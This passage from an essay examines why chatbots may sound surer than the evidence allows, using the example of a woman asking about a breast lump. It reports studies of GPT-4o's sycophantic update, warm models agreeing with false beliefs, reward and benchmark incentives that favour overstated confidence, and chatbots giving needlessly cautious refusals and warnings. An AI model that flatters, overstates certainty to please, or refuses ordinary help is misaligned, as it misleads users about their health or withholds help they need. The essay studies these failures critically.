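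A related experiment shows the risk of removing too much. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. In the best-ranked model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength version did no harm. Full removal apparently discarded some useful information about confidence.

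### Biased scores and the trained chatbot

Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the repaired scores or measure how much of the bias a chatbot would learn. Lamparth and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, came closer to measuring this. They trained a small Llama model using the best-ranked Skywork reward model, which had lost 27.1 points of accuracy because of hedges. Surprisingly, ordinary RLHF barely changed the Llama model's stated confidence or its accuracy.

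A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make a chatbot more overconfident, although Leng and colleagues did find a rise in confidence. There are several possible reasons for the difference. The training run was short, and the starting model had already been through Meta's chat training, so it may have rarely hedged to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues also measured the model's explicitly stated confidence, which can stay the same while the wording of its answers changes.

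Because reward models often favour long answers, the researchers added a penalty for length, and the model became more overconfident. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the shorter wording as confidence.

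They call this bias substitution, because suppressing one feature moves the pressure to another. The same could happen after the hedging repair, which is a reason to test the repair in a full training run. A harmless-looking request for brevity could also cause it. A developer who wanted a shorter reply about the lump might get one without the word "probably", and perhaps without the advice to have the lump examined.

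## Whether models sound certain because certainty comforts

Reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure" even when the answer is right, but the penalty doesn't reveal why raters preferred the plainer answers. They may have found doubt upsetting, taken it as a sign of ignorance, or disliked the extra words. Comfort can be the reason only if three things are true:

1. Confident wording relieves the people who rate answers more than hedged wording does.
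2. They give higher ratings because of that relief.
3. Developers train on those ratings, and the model learns to sound surer.

The evidence that certainty comforts people comes mostly from medicine. Viewers worried more after watching a video of a doctor who voiced more doubt, and firm reassurance calmed even very health-anxious patients for a few hours. Researchers don't seem to have measured this in people rating chatbot answers.

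The second step has the least support, since most of those viewers preferred the doctor who worried them more. It is also hard to isolate. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot reduced people's distress. These people were more willing to recommend the chatbot (7.92 on a scale from 0 to 10) than a comparison group was to recommend an app that offered only a survey (5.80). But they also found the chatbot more empathetic and credible, and 61.7% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the comparison group. Any of these differences could explain the higher score, and the experiment didn't vary how sure the chatbot sounded.

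### An update that users liked

The third step has better support, partly because of a mistake at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update that went wrong added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

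Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the version because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

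Users' approval can therefore change how a model behaves, although OpenAI changed several things at once and described its assessment as early. The episode is weaker evidence that models sound certain because certainty comforts people. OpenAI didn't report that the model had become more certain in its factual claims, and some of its behaviour was hardly soothing, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and reinforcing their negative emotions. Users may have liked being agreed with, which calms someone who hopes to be well but makes an angry person angrier.

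### Training a model to be warm

If models overclaim to comfort people, training a model to be more comforting should make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested something close to this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original version.

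| Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the set. The average rise was 7.43 points after the researchers allowed for differences between models and question sets. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any figure in the table.)

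When the user expressed sadness, warm models had an error rate 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the gap. Warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, businesslike versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so additional training alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but length alone doesn't explain the mistakes either, because adjusting for it reduced the average rise in errors only to 6.99 points.

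This study is the best evidence that a comforting style can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't establish that comfort makes models sound certain. In the rewriting instructions, which appear in the study's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers asked for "sincere reassurance and encouragement", but also for empathy, informal language and a sense of closeness. Any of these could have caused the errors. The researchers counted wrong answers but didn't measure how sure the answers sounded. On three of the four question sets, they also left out replies in which a model said it didn't know, so the results can't show whether warm models gave such replies less often. Warm models could still hedge. One suggested that a patient's symptoms "could point to" bipolar disorder and added that only a professional could say.

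The models also learned from rewritten examples, so raters' relief played no part in the training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the errors. Raters may reward warmth over correctness, or kindness and honesty may often conflict in the human writing that models learn from. If the second is right, a model could learn to put comfort ahead of accuracy even if no one rated its answers. The study didn't test fear, which matters most for the woman with the lump.

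### Warmth, competence and reliance

A friendly manner can also affect how much people rely on an answer. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents that expressed the same degrees of confidence. One agent began half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, the greetings made the agent seem 33% warmer and 8% more competent, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm here to help" made the agent seem about 26% warmer but had no detectable effect on reliance.

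When the researchers analysed perceived warmth, competence and human likeness together, competence mattered most for reliance. Greetings may therefore increase reliance mainly by making an agent seem more capable.

Another of their experiments suggests that people treat confident wording as information. Participants relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an agent that usually sounded very sure than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. The phrase was equally soothing from either agent, but from the first it was less confident than usual, which gave participants a reason to be careful.

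Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. The chatbot was either neutral or warm, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could check its answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high among people who had the warm version (p = 0.030).

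The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore increase agreement in general, without making people especially prone to accept errors. Warmth had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's answers or on whether they checked other sources. Yazan and colleagues didn't measure worry or relief, and their questions, on subjects such as forests and internet access, gave participants little reason to worry.

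### Tests that reward guessing

Models could learn to sound certain even if no human ever rated them. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks mark an answer as right or wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer does better by guessing. Likewise, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

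Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right should expect this score if it answers:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats declining when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

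In the invented breast lump example, "This is not cancer" is right 90% of the time. On an ordinary test, that answer would average 0.9 points, while "I can't tell from a description" would score zero. Declining would score better only if the test deducted more than nine points for a wrong answer. The incentive to guess doesn't depend on the woman's fear and would be the same for a question about forests.

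A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), examined ten influential benchmarks. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors. The paper also compares two older OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
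| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty | −56.2 | −4.8 |

Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The same incentive can discourage developers from adopting a safeguard. The researchers had four models from different companies answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each mistake lost a point. A developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would have reason to leave the safeguard out.

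These incentives explain guessing better than they explain missing hedges. A test that checks only the final answer gives "probably Paris" the same mark as "Paris", so dropping "probably" doesn't raise a model's score. The 2026 paper treats answers as right, wrong or withheld, and says it would be desirable to adapt tests to phrases such as "I would guess".

### Training without human ratings

Much of today's training also uses right-or-wrong rewards, such as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and awards one point or none. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that this later training harms calibration because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake.

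Changing the reward can correct overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers trained a model to give a calibrated estimate of whether its answer was right. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. This worked without changing how raters feel about doubt. The result doesn't prove that a badly designed reward caused the overconfidence, though, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause.

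Models may also copy their confidence from human writing, a possibility that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. The format of the answer also affects how certain a model sounds. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it had the option to abstain and 80% when it gave a number. A rating of "5" is hardly more comforting than the words "I'm certain", so comfort is unlikely to explain the difference.

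### Raters with nothing to fear

Even when people do rate the answers, many are paid to judge replies to someone else's question. A rater comparing two answers about a stranger's lump isn't worried that she has cancer herself. If she marks down "I'm not sure", she may think the chatbot is ignorant, as people did with sports forecasters who doubted themselves, or she may see the hedge as clutter. If she wanted comfort, "definitely" should appeal to her at least as much as a plain statement, but the reward model that researchers tested scored the plain statement higher.

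Even if paid raters don't feel comforted themselves, they could reward comfort by choosing the answers they think a frightened person would like to hear. That would train models to be soothing, based on the raters' guesses about what comforts other people.

People who press the thumbs-up button, by contrast, are often judging answers to their own questions, but probably only a small share of those questions are frightening. Suppose worried users give 5% of all ratings and prefer the confident answer 75% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 55% of the time (these figures are invented). The overall preference would be 56%, only one percentage point higher than without the worried users.

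Their influence on answers to frightening questions could be much greater. A reward model scores an answer together with the question, so it could learn to favor confident wording more for some kinds of questions than for others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.20 and a 75% preference to a gap of 1.10. A chatbot trained on those scores might sound far too sure when answering questions about lumps, even if it sounds only slightly too sure when answering questions about forests.

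Researchers could look for this pattern in existing reward models by adding the same hedge to answers about frightening and trivial matters. A larger drop in score on the frightening questions would fit the comfort explanation but wouldn't prove it, because raters may also expect more expertise on medical questions and judge doubt more harshly there.

### Flattery and unwarranted certainty

OpenAI's users rewarded flattery and agreement, which are different from unwarranted certainty. A chatbot can flatter while hedging, as in "This may be one of the best essays I've read." It can also be unjustifiably certain in a way that would please hardly anyone, as when it says "This is definitely cancer" based only on a typed description.

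*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when the question is neutral, because otherwise the model may simply lack the right answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also treats excessive praise as a separate failure, and finds it in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning tasks.

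When someone asks for reassurance, a chatbot's answer can be both flattering and unjustifiably certain. If a woman who has found a lump writes, "Please just tell me it's nothing," the reply "It's nothing" gives her what she asked for but claims more than the chatbot can know. A model might give that reply because it agrees with users, because it soothes them, or because it guesses the most likely answer, and we couldn't tell which from the reply alone.

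The answer to a different message from her, such as "I'm certain this is cancer," could help tell these explanations apart. A model that mainly agrees with users would tend to confirm her fear, while one that mainly soothes them would tell her she is wrong. A model that guesses the most likely answer would also say it isn't cancer, but it should be just as firm when the user is calm.

A test scenario in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) comes close to the first of these messages. A teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She asks for reassurance rather than problem-solving, although she says reassurance "helps for maybe twelve minutes". AI judges gave GPT-4.1 a 9.0 and GPT-5 a 4.5 for holding back advice. Holding back may have been right, since she already had an appointment. But the score doesn't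 measure whether a reply was honest about the lump, so a developer who trained on it alone could reward false comfort.

Researchers running such tests also don't usually ask people how a reply made them feel. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed sycophancy research and concluded that it doesn't evaluate human perception. A study can therefore show that a model agrees too much without showing whether users felt flattered, comforted or suspicious.

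### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the comfort explanation by randomly assigning people who are worried about a real symptom to read a hedged, plain or emphatic version of the same facts. These people would report their worry before and after reading the answer, rate it, and say how accurate and competent it seemed. Calm people would rate the same answers for comparison.

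The researchers could then estimate how much of any preference for confident wording comes from relief:

difference in rating = (a × b) + c

Here a is the extra relief that the confident version brings, b is how much each point of relief raises the rating, and c is the rest of the preference, which covers every other reason for it. Suppose the confident version lowers worry by two more points than the hedged one, each point of relief adds 0.1 to the rating, and people rate the confident version 0.5 points higher. Relief would then account for 0.2 of the 0.5 points.

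The weak point is b, the effect of relief on ratings. People who believe an answer may feel relieved and also rate it highly, even if the relief adds nothing to the rating. Asking people how accurate they think the answer is would help, but the researchers should also vary the circumstances, because the explanations predict different results.

| Possible reason for preferring confident wording | When the preference should change |
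|---|---|
| It brings relief | It should be stronger in worried people, and weaker the next day if their worry has returned |
| Hedges suggest ignorance | It should be weaker when people know that nobody could be certain |
| Hedges are clutter | It should be weaker when both versions are equally long and easy to read |

The last stage would be to train two copies of a chatbot, one on the worried people's ratings and one on the calm people's. If the first copy sounded more certain than the second when answering the same frightening questions, and relief explained the difference in ratings, all three steps of the comfort explanation would have support.

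No published study seems to have done this, though some work from 2026 covers parts of it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants remember users' preferences, predicts that people with a high need for cognitive closure will want uncertainty hidden. It also describes an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect, but readers who liked to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it. An average across all raters could similarly hide a group that strongly dislikes doubt, but that dislike would not show that certainty comforts them.

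Other researchers are trying to find when in training the problem begins. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) proposes comparing versions of a model from before and after each stage, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines the related question of when sycophancy begins. GPT-3 and Llama 2 shifted from hedges to intensifiers after RLHF, which suggests that human ratings played some part. If a newer model already sounded too sure before it was trained on any human ratings, raters' wish for comfort could have worsened the problem but not started it.

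## Whether comfort can justify sounding surer than the evidence

A chatbot that overstates its confidence might still be kind to a frightened person. Doctors once thought it acceptable to spare patients distress by not telling them they had terminal cancer. Cox and colleagues, in their study of doctors' videos, describe how Western medicine gradually moved away from this practice in the later twentieth century. But doctors still withhold some things, and their reasons could apply to a chatbot too.

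### The case for sparing people

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's right to withhold important information when they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A few bad nights would hardly count as serious harm. Doctors have also defended silence on the wider grounds that patients will worry, that they won't understand the details, and that doctors don't have time to explain everything (from a legal article by Jones, quoted by Cox and colleagues). A chatbot has the time, so only the first two reasons could apply to it.

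The claim that a frightened person can't use a list of possibilities is harder to dismiss. Medical ethics gives great weight to autonomy, which roughly means running one's own life according to one's own plans. That requires understanding, and information that overwhelms someone may leave them less able to choose. Cox and colleagues cite an argument by Rees that withholding information can, in rare cases, promote a patient's autonomy. If the woman with the lump were given eight possible causes, she might take in only the word "cancer". Bruce Thomas's trial also gives some evidence that overclaiming can help, although a later trial found no such benefit.

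However, most of these arguments support withholding information, while "This is not cancer" makes a claim. A chatbot could leave out the list of possible causes without claiming to know which one is right. Therapeutic privilege is a right to withhold information, so it doesn't automatically cover a false claim of certainty.

Silence can be almost as misleading as overclaiming, because a patient may take a doctor's silence as an all-clear. But if she then asks whether she could have cancer, the silent doctor can answer honestly, while a doctor who has already said "definitely not" would have to retract that first.

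### Consent and the patient's own plans

UK law now favours telling patients more. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not warned her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was left severely disabled. The obstetrician had thought that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean.

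Under the ruling, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The court kept therapeutic privilege as a limited exception.

The obstetrician withheld the information because it would have affected the mother's decision, which is why the mother needed it. Telling the woman "This is definitely not cancer" could also affect a decision, by removing her reason to have the lump examined.

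*Montgomery* concerned the risks of treatment rather than doubt about a diagnosis, and it binds doctors, not chatbots. But the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, also tells them to explain any uncertainty about a diagnosis. Yet in an earlier study by the same team, some doctors who were unsure of a diagnosis did not say so. Doctors have cited avoiding worry as a reason both for disclosing doubt and for hiding it.

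People may also want the truth when they have no decision to make. Many viewers of the doctors' videos said only that they wanted to understand the situation. In another study, patients with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb, often considered being told about diagnostic uncertainty "the lesser of two evils".

Cox and colleagues point to repeated findings that dying patients value honesty even when the outlook is poor. Doctors used to misjudge this and said little to such patients about how long they might live, assuming that they didn't want to know or would suffer from knowing.

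### Guessing who can bear the truth

A speaker who wants to comfort only those who need it has to identify them. Age, sex and education don't reliably predict how much patients want to know, and neither did the questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty in the video study. Guessing can also be unfair. Cox and colleagues cite American research in which Black patients received less information from their doctors than white patients did. A doctor who guesses from patients' appearance whether they can cope may add to such gaps.

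Doctors can ask patients what they want to know, but patients can't ask for information they don't know exists. Few patients with a bad headache realise that a normal brain scan doesn't completely rule out a bleed. Patients from minority groups also tend to ask fewer questions, so relying on patients to ask can favour those who are already confident.

A chatbot has to guess how a user feels from typed words. Jackson and colleagues found that models explained probabilities less often to users who sounded anxious. This amounts to deciding that these users should know less, whether or not any developer intended it.

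Sounding surer than the evidence also puts trust at risk. Witnesses lose more credibility over a confident mistake than over a hesitant one, and a patient who discovers that her doctor hid his doubts has reason to question everything else he told her. If people learn that chatbots sound sure in order to be kind, even well-founded reassurance will lose its value. Hailey, the patient who asked ChatGPT "Are you just saying that?", already doubted its reassurance.

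Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should lean towards disclosing uncertainty unless a patient has made clear that they don't want it. They argue, partly on utilitarian grounds, that openness should produce the best outcome for most patients because most viewers preferred the more openly uncertain doctor.

Counting how many people prefer openness ignores how strongly they prefer it. If 64 people in a hundred each gained one unit of wellbeing from openness and the other 36 each lost two, the group would be 8 units worse off. An exception for people who decline the information would reduce that loss. A woman who knows that odds frighten her could tell the chatbot so before it answers. That would justify leaving the odds out, but not sounding surer than the evidence.

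### What the relief would have to be worth

Someone who cares only about consequences could still defend a comforting overstatement if it did more good than harm. Suppose the emphatic reply gives each of the hundred women some extra relief, r, and leads three of the ten with cancer to put off an examination, each suffering harm h (the three is invented). The reply does more good than harm only if

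100 × r > 3 × h

Comfort would justify the surer wording only if one late diagnosis were less than about 33 times as bad as one woman's extra relief is good. That is hard to believe when the relief may last less than a day in the most health-anxious patients. The calculation also leaves out any loss of trust.

The result changes when the danger is remote. If one person in a million had the feared disease, even brief relief for everyone else could outweigh the harm to that person. But at those odds, "You don't need to worry about this" would hardly overstate the evidence. The case for comfort is therefore strongest when a speaker barely needs to exaggerate, and in those cases a chatbot may be more likely to err by sounding too cautious.

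### When caution does the harm

*Position* calls excessive caution "over-alignment". On this view, some developers have gone so far in training chatbots to avoid harmful answers that the chatbots' answers become unreasonable. An anxious person who is given an overstated account of a danger might wash until their skin is damaged, avoid a clinic for fear of infection, or have tests they don't need.

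The paper also questions whether the caution serves users or the company. If a company makes its chatbot over-cautious to avoid blame, it sacrifices anxious users' peace of mind to protect itself. That conflicts with Kant's principle that people should never be used merely as a means.

The evidence is weaker than the argument. Two members of the research team who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder helped write 21 questions based on real or imagined worries. In August 2025, the team put these questions to the web versions of three chatbots. One of the question writers then labelled the answers without being shown which chatbot wrote each one.

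| Share of answers that | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised a medical visit the rater thought unnecessary | 52% | 19% | 0% |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| Emphasised the worst outcomes | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Declined to answer | 14% | 0% | 0% |

A second person labelled ten of the answers. The two raters' agreement averaged 0.53, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For some labels, such as whether an answer was balanced, agreement was close to 0. They agreed perfectly about unnecessary medical visits, but only one of the ten answers got that label.

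The study also measured only the answers, so it can't show that they made people more anxious. It tested only for too much caution, so a chatbot that told every user to relax would have done well on most of these measures, even if it missed real emergencies. The large gap between Gemini and Qwen suggests that over-caution isn't inevitable, but the results can't show that Qwen gave safer advice overall.

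One common defence of caution is that a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary warning. The paper replies that developers can protect anxious people without endangering others, because the wording of a question often reveals anxiety. But anxious people get ill too, and a chatbot that can't tell harmless symptoms from serious ones has to warn about both. If it warned less often, it would miss some illnesses. A more accurate chatbot could reduce both missed illnesses and unnecessary warnings. The paper concedes much of this by allowing that some excess caution may be acceptable until models improve. All three chatbots it tested are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

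Another objection is that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance at all. The researchers agree, but point out that many will anyway, and that many don't know they have the disorder. They cite two studies in which diagnosis came about 5 and 13 years after the first symptoms.

### Doubt that protects the speaker

In one of the paper's examples, doctors had judged a user's chest pain harmless more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it was not a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. GPT-5 rated the risk of an emergency as low, advised against going to the emergency room and suggested long-term care, but warned the user to act on new or severe symptoms.

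Both replies were cautious, but Gemini's disclaimer would fit almost any question. It guarded against blame without indicating how likely danger was. GPT-5's warning was more useful because it depended on the facts and included what would change the advice.

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and it hedges 80% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. The odds that a hedged answer is wrong are then 4:9, or about a 31% chance, compared with 1:9 for answers overall. If the chatbot adds the same hedge to every answer, the odds stay at 1:9 and readers learn nothing from the hedge.

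Overly cautious answers can also sound far too certain. Another user, unsure whether a passing dog had touched them, asked Gemini about rabies. It told them to treat any exposed skin and contact medical authorities immediately, but it would have been more accurate to say plainly that the risk was very low. But advising the woman with the lump to have it examined is not defensive, because a one-in-ten chance of cancer is a good reason to go.

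### The "polite liar"

Doctors who hid a diagnosis at least knew the truth and had the patient's welfare in mind. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that a chatbot's confidence typically involves no such knowledge or concern. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it makes the right impression.

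DeVilling applies this to preference training, arguing that it rewards confident answers whether or not the model has grounds for them. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" because it comes from the reward and doesn't require the model to have any intentions.

If this is right, therapeutic privilege can't excuse a chatbot as it might a doctor. The privilege depends on someone judging that the truth would seriously harm a particular patient, and no one makes that judgment when a chatbot picks up a soothing tone from ratings. A developer could try to make it in advance by writing a policy for frightened users, but would then be deciding for millions of people it has never met.

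DeVilling overstates the indifference to truth, however, in writing that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that training doesn't push a model towards it. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to favour correct answers, and OpenAI includes correctness among its reward signals. Training therefore does reward truth, though perhaps too little when raters can't check the answer. *The Polite Liar* offers illustrations rather than new data, so it can't show how large the shortfall is.

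The indifference also depends on how developers train the model. DeVilling proposes collecting ratings that reward models for admitting justified doubt and penalise them for unsupported confidence. Similar training worked in at least one experiment, which rewarded a model for calibrated confidence. But companies may be reluctant to use it. DeVilling cites work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, but users found them less helpful.

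DeVilling also proposes a ratio for judging whether wording fits the evidence:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A ratio near 1 means the answer's confidence matches its support. A much higher ratio means the answer overclaims, and a much lower one means it is too cautious. The ratio usefully treats both as failures, but DeVilling acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to measure the support.

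### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 organises this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which presumably covers a user's fear.

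The Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also warns against two mistakes that bear on comfort. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". Telling the woman "It's nothing" because she will like the answer would be the first mistake, and deciding for her that she can't cope with the odds would be the second.

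Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. It can raise these points but shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This is close to Cox and colleagues' position, and it would rarely allow the model to overstate its certainty to comfort someone.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification matters for anxious users, whose questions may assume that a remote danger is a real one.

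Anthropic describes its constitution, a document setting out its aims for its Claude models, as offering advice on difficult tradeoffs, "like balancing honesty with compassion". Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. A rule can require a model to admit uncertainty, but wording that admission for someone who is frightened still takes judgment.

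These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The October version drops most of the detailed guidance on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Removing "probably" from "the lump is probably not cancer" would change the claim, though a user who asks for short, firm answers might expect the chatbot to leave the word out.

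## Ways to answer honestly and still relieve worry

A company can write honesty about uncertainty into its guidelines, but a model learns mainly from what its training rewards. If training rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess scores as well as an answer the model knows. One remedy is to have the model state how confident it is, and to reward it both for correct answers and for confidence that matches how often it is right.

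### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model in this way. It reasoned about each question, then gave an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for a right answer, and the second deducts more the further the stated confidence was from the outcome. A wrong answer given with complete confidence earns −1, while a wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

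Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 0.7, it earns 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.49. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 or −1, which averages only 0.40. Understating doesn't pay either, since stating 0.5 earns 0.45. If p is the chance of being right, the general result is

average reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore scores highest when q equals p. Its score is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the scoring also rewards choosing that answer.

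Without the first term, the reward would cover only the match between confidence and outcome, and a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, allowed this.

They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared the trained model with the same model before training and with a version trained on a right-or-wrong reward.

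| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward for honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half that of the right-or-wrong version but still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Instructions alone helped much less. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

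This training needs questions with known answers. To use it for breast lumps, developers would need women's descriptions of their lumps paired with what doctors later found.

### What a bonus for satisfied users would do

Now suppose that developers also reward user satisfaction, and that users are more satisfied the surer an answer sounds. Let the bonus be s × q, where s is the strength of that preference. (This is an illustration, and Damani and colleagues used no such bonus.) The average reward becomes

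average reward = 2pq − q² + sq

When q rises slightly, this changes at a rate of 2p − 2q + s. The reward peaks where that rate is zero, so the best confidence to state is

q = p + s/2

or 1, if p + s/2 is more than 1. With a bonus of 0.4, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 90%, and a model with a 50% chance does best by stating 70%. Every answer with at least an 80% chance of being right comes out at 100%, so users can't tell an 80% answer from a 99% one. In the example of the lump, where the honest figure is 90%, a bonus of 0.2 is enough to produce complete certainty.

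The model still gets the highest score by choosing the most likely answer, so a developer who checked only accuracy would notice nothing wrong. The overstatement would be the same whether users find confidence soothing or take it as a sign of knowledge. Correcting the satisfaction score, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging in reward models, would mean bringing s closer to zero.

### Rewarding what a reader comes to believe

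People usually read sentences, not confidence scores. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore based the reward on what someone would believe after reading the answer. They used Llama 2, now a very old model, and trained it in two stages:

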